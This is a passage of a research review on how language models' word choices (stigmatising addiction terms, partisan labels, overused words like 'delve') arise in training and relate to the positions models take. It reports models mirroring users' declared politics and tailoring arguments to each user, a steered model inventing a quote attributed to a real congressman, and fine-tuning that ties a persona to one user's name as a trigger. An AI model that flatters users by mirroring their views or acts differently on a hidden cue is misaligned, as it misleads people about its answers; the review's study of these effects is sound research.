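Topic is less of a problem for counts of clinical vocabulary, because the auditors look for labels that have direct substitutes. For example, "person with a substance use disorder" can replace "addict" in nearly any answer.

Yichen Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models 60 questions about alcohol use, alcohol-related liver disease and drug use. Physicians checked the answers against guidance from two US research institutes. At least one stigmatising term appeared in 35.4% of the answers, according to *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, an announcement by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Wang and several of the other researchers work. The figure fell to 6.3% after the researchers changed the prompts to steer the models away from such terms. The announcement describes this as an 88% reduction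 in likelihood, which is correct for the odds, but the share of answers containing such terms fell by 82%.

The audit's standard was strict, since the hospital group's list of terms to avoid includes "junkie" but also "alcoholism" and "habit", which many people use without hostility. The official names of the two institutes would fail it, because one contains "Drug Abuse" and the other contains both "Alcohol Abuse" and "Alcoholism". Longer answers were also more likely to contain a listed term, as expected if each extra sentence is another chance to use one. The 35.4% figure is therefore better read as the share of answers that a careful specialist would want to edit than as the share that insult anyone. Some people reject such lists altogether. Morris and colleagues favour the newer terms but acknowledge an objection that this is "word policing", which can provoke resistance and distract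 from more important action.

Human medical writing seems to be no better. *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* reports a review of the websites of American liver transplant centres. Of the 82 that described alcohol-related conditions, 72 used terms such as "alcoholic" or "alcohol abuse". So did 18 of the 39 addiction psychiatry websites that described alcohol use disorder. These figures aren't directly comparable with the audit's, because a website is longer than an answer and the lists of terms differ. But they make it unsurprising that models trained on medical text use "alcoholic", and suggest that a model that never used it would write differently from many clinicians.

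In *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, de Vries and Schaub (2026) report that the models in Wang's audit used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly when the prompt already contained them. They describe a similar inconsistency in an earlier audit by Hackl, who found that ChatGPT used person-first language ("person with an addiction") much less reliably for addiction than for conditions such as depression, and sometimes introduced labels that weren't person-first unprompted.

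Hackl asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, seven to ten questions for each of a series of discouraged phrases, and calculated how often the answers replaced the phrase with a person-first one. The rate was close to 100% for "schizophrenic patients" and similar labels, but around 30% for labels related to addiction and obesity. ChatGPT always repeated "cancer patients" or "patients with cancer", whichever the question used.

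Hackl also found that questions about "epileptic people" nearly always got person-first answers, while questions about "epileptic patients" got them less than 60% of the time. The word "patients" probably made the answers more like medical papers, which often use the blunter form. Between 2018 and 2023, "diabetic patient" or its plural appeared in the titles of 7,747 research papers. The person-first phrases that some users hear as clinical jargon may therefore come more from guidance about inclusive language than from how clinicians write.

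These audits make it unlikely that the labels express the model's own view of people who drink. The same model uses "alcoholic" with one user and "person with alcohol use disorder" with another, and an extra instruction removes most of the stigmatising terms. When a model consistently avoids a term the user has used, as ChatGPT does with "retarded child", that is better evidence that somebody trained it to avoid a word. Hackl's percentages are rough, though, because they come from one old model and only a handful of questions per phrase.

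### Autistic people or people with autism

An audit of this kind needs a correct answer, and for some groups there isn't an agreed one. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, authors should avoid equating people with their conditions and should put the person first, which means writing "person with autism" rather than "autistic person". But *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of the autistic adults surveyed in the United States by Taboas and colleagues (2023) preferred identity-first language such as "autistic person". An index that rewarded person-first wording would score a model highest for using the form that most of these adults did not want.

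Rizvi and colleagues also show that people find it hard to agree on which wording is offensive. They collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and trained nine annotators, at least three of whom identified as neurodivergent, to label those that were prejudiced against autistic people. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 100 sentences with especially high disagreement, 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes. Some were hard to judge because they used labels for how well a person functions, which many autistic people object to, and the annotators couldn't tell whether the writer was autistic and asking for advice.

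A chatbot has no such membership to settle the matter. If it says "person with autism", an autistic user may take that as the wording of an institution that didn't consult autistic people. If it says "autistic person", a nurse may take that as the wording of someone who missed the training. Both reactions have some basis, since each form follows one group's advice, but neither form shows what the model or its developer thinks about autism. The 87% figure also comes from one country and leaves 13% who did not prefer identity-first language, so a developer who switched to "autistic person" everywhere would still be using the wrong form for some people.

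### Which training stage shapes the style

Labels are the most noticeable part of a register, but grammar is also part of it, and linguists have a standard way of measuring it. In 1988 Douglas Biber counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, in texts from 23 registers. He grouped features that tend to occur together into six dimensions and gave each text a score on each dimension. One dimension runs from "involved" language, typical of conversation, to "informational" language, typical of academic prose. Another measures how narrative a text is.

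In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) compared model and human writing on 66 of Biber's linguistic features. They gave models 500 words of human text and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), tuned models used present participial clauses ("the board approved the plan, citing its low cost") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, which turn verbs or adjectives into nouns ("the implementation of the plan"), 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. The base versions of Meta's Llama model wrote more like people than the tuned versions did.

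In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) obtained a similar result with 16 models and a varied collection of British English. They also gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with the real one. Because human style also varies within a text, they divided each model's average shift by a measure of how much the two halves of the human texts differed. Most models moved towards informational language and towards spelling out what they referred to. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human writing most closely, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between the halves of the human texts. In one example, a memoir about the word "hope", Llama continued in much the same plain style, while the tuned GPT-4.5 wrote of "deep, soul-sustaining hope".

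These results suggest that the later stages of training shift a model's style, but the test favours base models, because they learned to continue texts. A tuned model tends to summarise the text or answer questions in it instead, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. The tuned Llama still failed completely on some texts. Instructions alone also have large effects on style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that ChatGPT used, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction.

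Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem of continuation by describing a situation to the model and giving it no text to imitate. They tested seven tuned models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. In all five registers, every model differed from human writing much more than two samples of human writing differed from each other. The models were especially bad at conversation, where all of them sounded less involved than people do. They used longer words than people in every register, and nearly always more nominalisations. Showing them up to three examples of human writing usually helped only a little.

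Which model was most human-like depended on the register, and bigger models weren't reliably more so. Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, so they only hypothesize that instruction tuning influenced the results. Their evidence is that Apertus, a Swiss model tuned on about four million examples, was closer to human writing in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, which was tuned on more than ten million. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the effect of tuning.

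Chatbots may sound institutional partly because they write in a narrow range of registers. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared human-written student essays and Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT's versions of both. The human essays clearly differed from the human entries. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main measure of style, and both were closer to human Wikipedia entries than to human essays. A second prompt produced more variation, but still less than people showed. If a model answers a personal question in something like an encyclopaedia's register, "alcohol use disorder" will fit the surrounding prose better than "drinking problem".

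Tuning has several parts, and comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which part caused a difference. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that training on human ratings made models' output significantly less varied than training on example answers alone. This points to the ratings as a cause of the sameness, though not necessarily of how often any particular word appears.

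Tuning does not always exaggerate a habit, and developers can also use it to remove one. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes a small test in which the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model used four em dashes in about 8,200 words and the tuned version used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are very few to draw a conclusion from.

The political phrases fit the same pattern, since the base models Rozado tested leaned less than the chatbots. He suggests that raters may bring in the norms of their own culture or guess what their employer wants, without anyone deciding to add a slant. He also suggests that base models often write incoherently, and the noise in that text could hide a lean that was there from the start.

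### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

The best-studied vocabulary that models acquired in training is not political. After ChatGPT appeared, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and identified 21 words whose use had jumped since 2020 for no obvious reason and which ChatGPT used more than scientists did. They then tried to find out why ChatGPT overuses these words.

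The words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, which counts against the obvious explanation that their frequency came from the training text. Juzek and Ward found no sign that any variety of English was especially rich in the 21 words, so their results don't support the popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English, through raters or writers whom AI companies had hired in Africa. However, their samples for most varieties were only about a million words, which is small for counting rare words.

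They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted the next word in abstracts, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base version did about equally well on human and ChatGPT abstracts, scoring 1.62 and 1.63. The tuned version did noticeably better on the ChatGPT abstracts, scoring 0.89 against 1.05 for the human ones. This suggests that the tuned Llama had acquired something that ChatGPT also had. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people had apparently become wary of abstracts that opened with a promise to "delve" into something.

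Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They first had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020, and compared the words each version used. The table shows how often four of those words occurred per million words.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
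| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| multifaceted | 0.6 | 11.9 |

The paper gives the increase in the use of "nuanced" as more than 8,000%, but that figure is imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice (0.6 times per million words, in about 2.3 million words). The direction of the change is much more certain. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in the tuned model's text than in what the scientists had written.

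Gemini also used the word "multifaceted" to describe the question about paedophilia. Llama's tuned version favoured the word in biomedical abstracts, where there was nothing to evade. Gemini is a different model, but the Llama result makes it more plausible that some of Gemini's hedging vocabulary was a general habit.

The second part of the 2025 study tested whether raters like these words. Juzek and Ward had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs that were equal in length but differed sharply in how many of the favoured words they contained. AI companies often hire raters from poorer countries, so they recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. The participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

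The preference is very slight, as Juzek and Ward expected. They propose that training can magnify a small but consistent preference, because a model that earns slightly better ratings for a word learns to use it more. Something similar happened with the goblins that OpenAI traced to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI could inspect the actual reward, whereas Juzek and Ward had to imitate the rating process from outside. They also didn't train a model on their participants' choices to see whether it would use "nuanced" more often.

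The experiment has other limitations. Juzek and Ward discarded about half of the ratings, mostly from people who failed attention checks. That is normal for online studies, but real raters may be careless too. The pairs were extreme cases, and a version full of words like "nuanced" may differ in other ways that people like. The researchers also removed every version containing any of 21 notorious AI words, since people had learned to distrust them. The experiment therefore supports the idea that raters reward this kind of vocabulary, but it didn't test "delve" itself.

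Human ratings are thus the leading explanation for these words, though the direct evidence is modest. Papers on other habits sometimes cite this explanation as though it covered those habits too. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' overuse of sentences that reject one description to offer a better one to ratings, but notes that this is an inference from research on single words. The same caution applies to contested terms. Juzek and Ward's raters compared summaries of biomedical research, so their choices don't show whether raters would also favour "person with alcohol use disorder" over "alcoholic", or "undocumented" over "illegal".

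## Experiments on whether a model's wording and its views move together

A user who infers a chatbot's politics from its vocabulary assumes that models which write "undocumented" also tend to take certain positions. Counts of partisan phrases can't test this well, because they depend on both the labels a model chose and the topics it wrote about. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one word and holding the rest constant. A model's "view" or "position" again means only the side that its answers take.

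Most of these experiments vary the wording of a model's input and score the position it takes in response. They can show that terms and positions are linked inside the model, but users need to know whether the terms a model chooses for itself predict its positions. Few researchers seem to have checked that directly.

### One question in two vocabularies

The most thorough test of this kind is POLI-SHIFT, from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ten models about ten disputed topics, including immigration, abortion and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. They set the questions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each topic had pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". A language model drafted the pairs of terms, and the researchers reviewed them.

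In one British pair, both versions state that the UK should provide military assistance to Ukraine. In the first, the aid goes to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the second, it goes to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation", Moscow's name for the war. The model picks one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5).

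Suppose a model agrees with the first version (4) and disagrees with the second (2). Its answer shifts by two points, and the pair counts as a reversal because the answers fall on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. If the model instead strongly agrees with the first version and agrees with the second, its answer shifts by one point and the pair does not count as a reversal.

The researchers also posed each pair as an open question, which the model answered in up to 50 words. Three language models then scored the answers on the same scale without being shown which wording had prompted them.

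In both formats, all ten models shifted their answers towards the side whose terms the question used. The shift averaged 0.74 points across models and formats. The table separates the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the three closed ones, which are available only through their developers' services.

| | Multiple choice | Open text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models: average shift in points | 1.10 | 0.66 |
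| Open-weight models: pairs with a reversal | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Closed models: average shift in points | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Closed models: pairs with a reversal | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Changing the terms reversed the open-weight models' positions in 16.9% of pairs and the closed models' positions in 4.2%, averaged over the two formats. But not every closed model was steadier. In multiple choice, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, much like the open-weight models, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%.

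The effect also varied widely by topic, from 1.10 points for Gaza to 0.28 for immigration, which has the best-known pair of contested terms. It was 0.86 for Ukraine. Immigration may have had the smallest shift because "undocumented" and "illegal" both convey that someone lacks permission to be in the country, whereas "unprovoked invasion" adds a claim that is relevant to whether to send aid.

### Did the models change their views?

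That extra claim makes the results hard to interpret. People have more reason to help the victim of an invasion if it was unprovoked, and less reason to help a government if it is a mere "regime". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that contested terms often carry different assumptions, so they say they are testing loaded wording rather than exact synonyms. A person with settled views on Ukraine might also agree less readily with the second statement, because agreeing would seem to endorse its description of the war.

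Multiple choice makes this worse, because a model can reject a term only by disagreeing with the whole statement. A model trained to reject Moscow's terms might therefore disagree with aid to "the Kiev regime", and the answer would be scored as a move towards Moscow's side. In open text, a model can support the aid and dispute the term. The shift on Ukraine was 0.83 points in open text and 0.89 in multiple choice, so this problem probably explains little of it. On LGBT+ rights, the shift was 0.33 in open text and 0.98 in multiple choice, so the problem could explain more of the multiple-choice result.

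A judge scoring open text may take a phrase such as "the Kiev regime" as a sign of opposition to aid, even if the model only copied it from the question. The scoring would then rely on the same inference that the experiment is supposed to test. The researchers found that the scores correlated strongly with human ratings of 200 answers (r = 0.85), but human raters may make the same inference.

Another explanation is mirroring, in which a model shifts towards the wording or position of the person it is talking to. A model might treat "illegal immigrants" as a clue that the user is conservative and adjust its answer. To test the effect of user information, the researchers put short biographies before neutrally worded questions from national election surveys. Stated ideology had a large effect, with the gap between answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranging from 0.61 points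 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

Models clearly mirror the politics a user declares. If a contested term worked only as a clue to the user's politics, it should have less effect than an outright statement of them. This was true for Qwen, where the terms shifted multiple-choice answers by 0.51 points, about a third of the effect of declared ideology. But the terms had more effect than the declaration on Cohere's Command A (1.19 points against 0.83) and GPT-6 Luna (1.01 against 0.68). The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in some models the terms also affect answers in another way, probably by changing what the question seems to claim.

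Averaged over the contested terms and a separate test of slanted premises, wording from the side the study labels "pro" (broadly the liberal side) moved models about three times as far from their answers to the survey questions as wording from the other side did. The models therefore don't simply copy the question's position. An existing lean might be the cause, but the study can't establish this.

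Explicit arguments can also change the positions models take. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) put arguments for or against a claim into the prompt and found that models' answers shifted significantly, switching sides completely on some questions about punishment. Answers about child abuse and pornography barely changed, which the paper attributes to safety training. A model's steadiness on one topic is therefore weak evidence that it will be steady on another.

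### Judgemental words in factual claims

*PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in German, gives a reason to doubt that models simply follow the user's vocabulary. The researchers collected factual claims from news articles, tweets and fact-checks, then replaced one word in each with a euphemism or a harsher synonym. In their example of a politically charged pair, "economic refugee" is the right-wing term and "person seeking protection" the left-wing one. Some substitutes were openly insulting, such as *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers") for coal power plants. Two annotators, one after the other, checked that each swap left the underlying fact unchanged, which reduced 3,677 candidates to 930 pairs.

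Six models then judged whether each claim was true or false. The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome, to separate the effect of judgemental words from that of political lean. Every model was more likely to answer "false" when a claim contained judgemental words. Political lean had a significant effect in only three of the six models, and its direction was inconsistent. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Instructing the models to be objective did not reliably help. With that instruction, Llama 3.3 70B went from favouring left-worded claims overall to favouring right-worded claims on economic topics.

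These null results for politics are somewhat uncertain. Annotators often disagreed about which way a word leaned, and most of them were economically left-wing by their own test results. Noisy labels make a real political effect harder to detect. The two models with some of the clearest political effects, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also often failed to give a usable answer. o4-mini failed on more than a fifth of claims, and Llama 4 Maverick failed on 15% with the simple prompt and 92% with the objective one.

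The result for judgemental words is firmer, but it may not show a bias. The annotators treated "government" and "puppet government" as stating the same fact. But a model could reasonably treat the insult as part of the claim, and judge "the puppet government raised taxes" false because the government is not a puppet, even if it did raise taxes.

This also helps explain why *PolBiX* seems to conflict with POLI-SHIFT. A loaded description can change a model's answer on whether Britain should send weapons, because that question has no agreed answer. When a claim can be checked, such as whether a tax went up, loaded wording gives the model something extra to reject. A user who calls coal plants "dirt slingers" may therefore find a chatbot more likely to agree with them about energy policy but less likely to confirm a statistic.

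### A partisan direction inside a model

Other researchers have looked for the link between wording and position inside the model. A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next fragment. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded these numbers while the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. This model has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

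At every layer Tam fitted a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Write h for the list of numbers and w for the list of weights. A tweet's partisan score is then

s = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. Moving h along it shifts the probe's rating of the text toward Republican or Democratic, depending on which way h moves.

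At layer 18 the direction had a separation score of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet would have a higher partisan score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The separation score was slightly lower, 0.935, on tweets that Tam had held back while fitting the probe. The two parties' average scores were nearly two standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 1.94).

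When Tam asked the model directly which party had posted a tweet, its answers were right only 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. That is probably true, but the probe had the advantage of being trained on a very large set of labelled tweets. The probe could also use any difference between the parties, including their topics and favourite phrases, so a high separation score doesn't show that the direction represents political views rather than political vocabulary.

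Steering is a better test because the researcher changes the direction and observes what the model writes. Tam added a multiple of w to h at layer 18 while the model was completing a sentence. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed left. When pushed right, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" in a quotation it invented and attributed to a real Republican congressman. It described Senator Bernie Sanders as a champion of the working class when pushed left and as "the radical left" when pushed right. In these cases wording and position changed together.

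In other examples, the wording and the position did not move together. After "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes led to arguments against repeal. The leftward text quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward text cited medical charities, so the source and tone changed but the position stayed the same. After "Packing the Supreme Court would be", a push to the left produced a warning against expanding the court and a push to the right produced a defence of the expansion's legality, roughly the reverse of the parties' usual positions. The direction seems to combine partisan style with partisan opinion, but only loosely. Tam presents selected examples, which can't show how often each outcome occurs.

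### When a formal register looks Republican

Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), compares the tuned model with its base version on 84 sentence openings. The base model took both its vocabulary and its position from the opening. It continued a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's voice, writing about free enterprise and limited government. For the American Civil Liberties Union, it wrote as "we" and defended prisoners' rights. It called Medicare for All "a disaster" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". Its partisan terms matched partisan positions, but both reflected the kind of text the prompt resembled rather than a consistent outlook.

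The tuned model gave balanced summaries instead, but almost all of its scores fell on the Republican side of the line. Tam traced about two-thirds of the average score to a constant that came from the tweets used in the analysis. The feature of the model's internal state that contributed most to the score responds to numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly.

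The probe had classified a register as partisan because of who used it in the reference material. Users can make the same mistake if they have mainly seen formal, carefully qualified prose in one political camp's publications.

Tam then steered both versions with narrower features, such as one for attacks on President Biden. This turned the base model's text on federal diversity programmes from praise into mockery, but the tuned model's answer stayed balanced. Tam infers that tuning disconnects partisan information from the output without erasing it. "Disconnects" may be too strong, since steering with the full partisan direction did change the tuned model's output in the first paper. At the same nominal strength, the full direction moved the partisan score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature did, so the tuned model's answer may have stayed balanced only because the steering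 was weak.

Both papers study one fairly small model from 2024, and larger models may be organised differently. If the result generalises, a chatbot's neutral wording is good evidence of how it normally answers, but not of how it would answer under pressure.

### Learning an outlook from a list of birds

Steering changes a finished model, so testing whether a model learns an outlook along with a vocabulary requires training one on the vocabulary alone. Betley and colleagues did something close to this in 2025. They trained GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use. The names express no opinion and mention no date, but the model still took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). In one answer it gave the number of American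 states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation in which later training selects among the many kinds of writer that a base model can imitate. Each training example favours the sort of character who would plausibly have written it. People who used the old bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so training on the names would also favour that century's beliefs about everything else.

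This explanation closely resembles speaker inference in people. If it is right, the effect should also depend on how exclusively a term belongs to one kind of writer. Training a model to use a widely shared term such as "alcohol use disorder" should then change its outlook much less than training it to use the old bird names, which hardly anyone but nineteenth-century naturalists wrote. A term that only campaigners use should change it more than a widely shared one. None of the work described here tests this prediction on political labels.

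The bird result also depends on the model and the training data. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that two small open-weight models trained only on the old names showed the persona in at most 10% of answers. In that training data, every request came from a user called Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from users with other names, each answered with bird names still in use, the persona appeared in more than 70% of answers to Michael and remained rare for everyone else. A vocabulary and its outlook can therefore become tied to a particular cue, such as the user's name.

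Experiments closer to politics give mixed results. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), models trained on harmless-looking economic material with a right slant later played down racial discrimination, while those trained on left-slanted material defended the threat of political violence. These were extreme answers to leading questions, and economic opinions overlap with political ones. But the paper reports the same effect after training on musical taste, which overlaps with politics much less directly.

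By contrast, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model on loyalty to sports teams changed its political answers, but not in a clear partisan direction. The paper suggests that the model may just have learned to express opinions, which it had previously declined to do. In any experiment of this type, a trained model may seem to have acquired a new view when it has only started to express one it already had.

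Training text can also affect whose views a model adopts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on matched political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's Grok model. The Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' views 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' views. The gap disappeared in the Grokipedia copy (−1.2 points). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the two encyclopaedias also differ in their claims and sources.

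The persona explanation would be more useful if it could predict which traits change together under which training. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, increased 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured the effect on the others. The way traits go together in people only modestly predicted how they changed when the researchers trained the models on example answers (a correlation of 0.32). Training for cooperation, for instance, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The side effects also differed between training on examples and training with rewards, which counts against a strong version of the persona explanation. Developers who teach a model a community's terms can't assume they know whether it will also adopt the community's views.

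### The words a model chooses for itself

One small study examined vocabulary and reasoning together in a chatbot's answers. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*) created new ChatGPT accounts and gave them information about imaginary users. One user prioritised gun rights and opposed abortion, another held the opposite views, and neither named a party. The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects.

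ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often when answering the Republican-sounding user, and "democracy" and "global" more often when answering the Democratic-sounding user. Its reasons also changed, even when the answers covered the same topics, so here its wording and its arguments did move together. The evidence is thin because it comes from a qualitative reading of a few answers, and because "economy" and "democracy" are different subjects rather than two words for the same thing.

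Mirroring also makes a chatbot's vocabulary a less reliable sign of its values. A chatbot that adapts both its words and its reasons to each user may lead a conservative and a progressive each to conclude that it shares their outlook. Its vocabulary would then be a fair guide to the rest of that answer but wouldn't reliably show what it tells other people.

To test this directly, a researcher could give a model a neutral prompt, such as a request to explain American border policy, and record which label it uses for immigrants without legal status. The researcher would then ask for its position on deportation and on unrelated matters such as the minimum wage, in fresh conversations that contain neither label. The test would need many models, because a model that always writes "undocumented" provides no variation to compare. If models that preferred different labels took different positions,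 users would have good reason to treat the label as evidence of a model's views.

If a model uses one side's label and also takes that side's position, the label may have led to the position, or both may have come from the same training text. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same articles, with "undocumented" changed to "illegal" for one copy, and then asking both about the minimum wage. The bird-name experiments suggest that the copies' answers could differ, but the small shift on immigration in POLI-SHIFT is a reason to expect that changing this one word would not make them differ much.

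## Experiments on what listeners infer about a speaker from a term

Users draw conclusions from a chatbot's labels whether or not the labels predict its positions. Psychologists have studied how people do this with human speakers, mainly politicians. Some experiments test whether listeners guess a speaker's politics correctly, and others test how a term changes what listeners think of the speaker.

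### Guessing a party from a word

Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2021), in *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, tested how well people can tell a speaker's party from ordinary words. They collected the words that members of the US House of Representatives spoke between 2012 and 2017, and scored each one by how much more likely a Republican was to say it than a Democrat:

score = log [P(word given Republican) / P(word given Democrat)]

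"Monetary" has a positive (Republican) score and "financial" a negative (Democratic) one. Bayes' rule uses the same ratio, so a listener who knew the scores could adjust a guess about the speaker's party by the right amount.

The researchers then ran four studies with American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Random guessing would get half the answers right. The effect size is roughly how much party affected people's answers, in standard deviations.

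| Task | Participants | Correct answers | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate single words that one party uses much more | 147 | 58.6% | 0.41 |
| Choose between two words with related meanings | 96 | 52.0% | 0.09 |
| Rate single words taken from 25 pairs of synonyms | 174 | 53% | 0.16 |
| Rate lists of five words from those pairs | 170 | 57.2% | 0.30 |

In the first study, participants could have guessed the party from a word's topic. The second study was meant to remove that clue but did so badly, because a program paired words that appear in similar contexts, such as "morning" and "evening". The third used hand-picked synonyms, and accuracy was still close to chance. It improved only when participants saw five words from the same party together.

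High accuracy was unlikely because the words are unreliable clues. Of the 2,408 words that also came up in the 2012 and 2016 presidential debates, only 59% leaned towards the same party there.

Some pairs were much easier than others. The five that people got right most often included "illegal" and "undocumented", and "aliens" and "immigrants". People were systematically wrong about "support" and "oppose". Republicans said "support" more, probably because they controlled the House and were bringing most of the bills. Listeners seem to notice the few labels that people argue about in public but miss most of the other differences between the parties' vocabularies. Readers may therefore notice a single "undocumented" but miss a lean that a count of partisan phrases like Rozado's would detect.

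The best-known result is that people recognise Republican language better than Democratic language. When given lists of five words, they correctly identified 64.7% of the Republican lists and 49.8% of the Democratic ones. In the university's announcement, *The Politics of Synonyms* (Kish, 2021), Oppenheimer suggests that Republicans' control of government had made their speech more familiar. He also notes that most participants were liberal, and that a party's verbal habits may be easier for outsiders to notice.

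A simpler explanation is that people tended to answer "Republican" whichever list they saw. If they were right about 49.8% of the Democratic lists, they answered "Republican" for the other 50.2%, so they gave that answer more than half the time overall. This habit would raise accuracy on Republican lists and lower it on Democratic ones, so the gap doesn't show that either party's words are easier to recognise. The gap was reversed in the second study, where people were right 53.7% of the time when asked to pick the more Democratic word and 50.4% of the time when asked to pick the more Republican one.

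Listeners can also detect a speaker's allegiance from grammar. People tend to describe a good deed by someone in their own group as a trait ("he is helpful") and a bad deed as a single event ("he hit someone"). They do the reverse for outsiders. In *Inferring Identity From Language*, Porter, Rheinschmidt-Same and Richeson tested whether listeners can infer a speaker's group from this habit.

*We Infer a Speaker's Social Identity from Subtle Linguistic Cues*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which participants read about a man named Peter. The researchers implied that he was either a Democrat or a Republican. In one version, Peter reaches for the handles of a wheelchair and the speaker concludes that he "is helpful". In the other, the speaker says only that Peter pushes the wheelchair up a ramp. Each speaker switched styles when describing Peter's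 rude behaviour. Participants who read the flattering version were more likely to think that the speaker belonged to Peter's group. The result was the same when the group was Christians instead of a political party.

Neither version contains a specialist or loaded term. A chatbot that calls one senator "obstructive" and says another "voted against the bill" might therefore seem to take a side, even if a developer has removed every contested label from its answers.

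Participants' own affiliations had no detectable effect on which group they thought the speaker belonged to, but did seem to influence how much they liked the speaker.

### Warmth and authenticity

*Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2020) reports a series of experiments on these reactions. In one, 305 Americans read a statement by an unnamed senator who called for a national conversation about a group of people but proposed nothing specific. The senator used either a careful label, such as "undocumented immigrants" or "people with learning disabilities", or a blunt one, such as "illegal immigrants" or "mentally challenged".

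On seven-point scales, participants rated the careful senator as warmer (4.31 against 3.60) but also as more easily influenced by other people (4.46 against 3.77). Each difference has a partial eta squared of 0.05, so the wording accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the analysis. The wording had no detectable effect on how competent the senator seemed.

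Rosenblum and colleagues describe the blunt senator as more "authentic", but their scale only measures whether he needs to do what others expect and usually does what they tell him. This is narrower than authenticity, because a person can resist influence and still be insincere.

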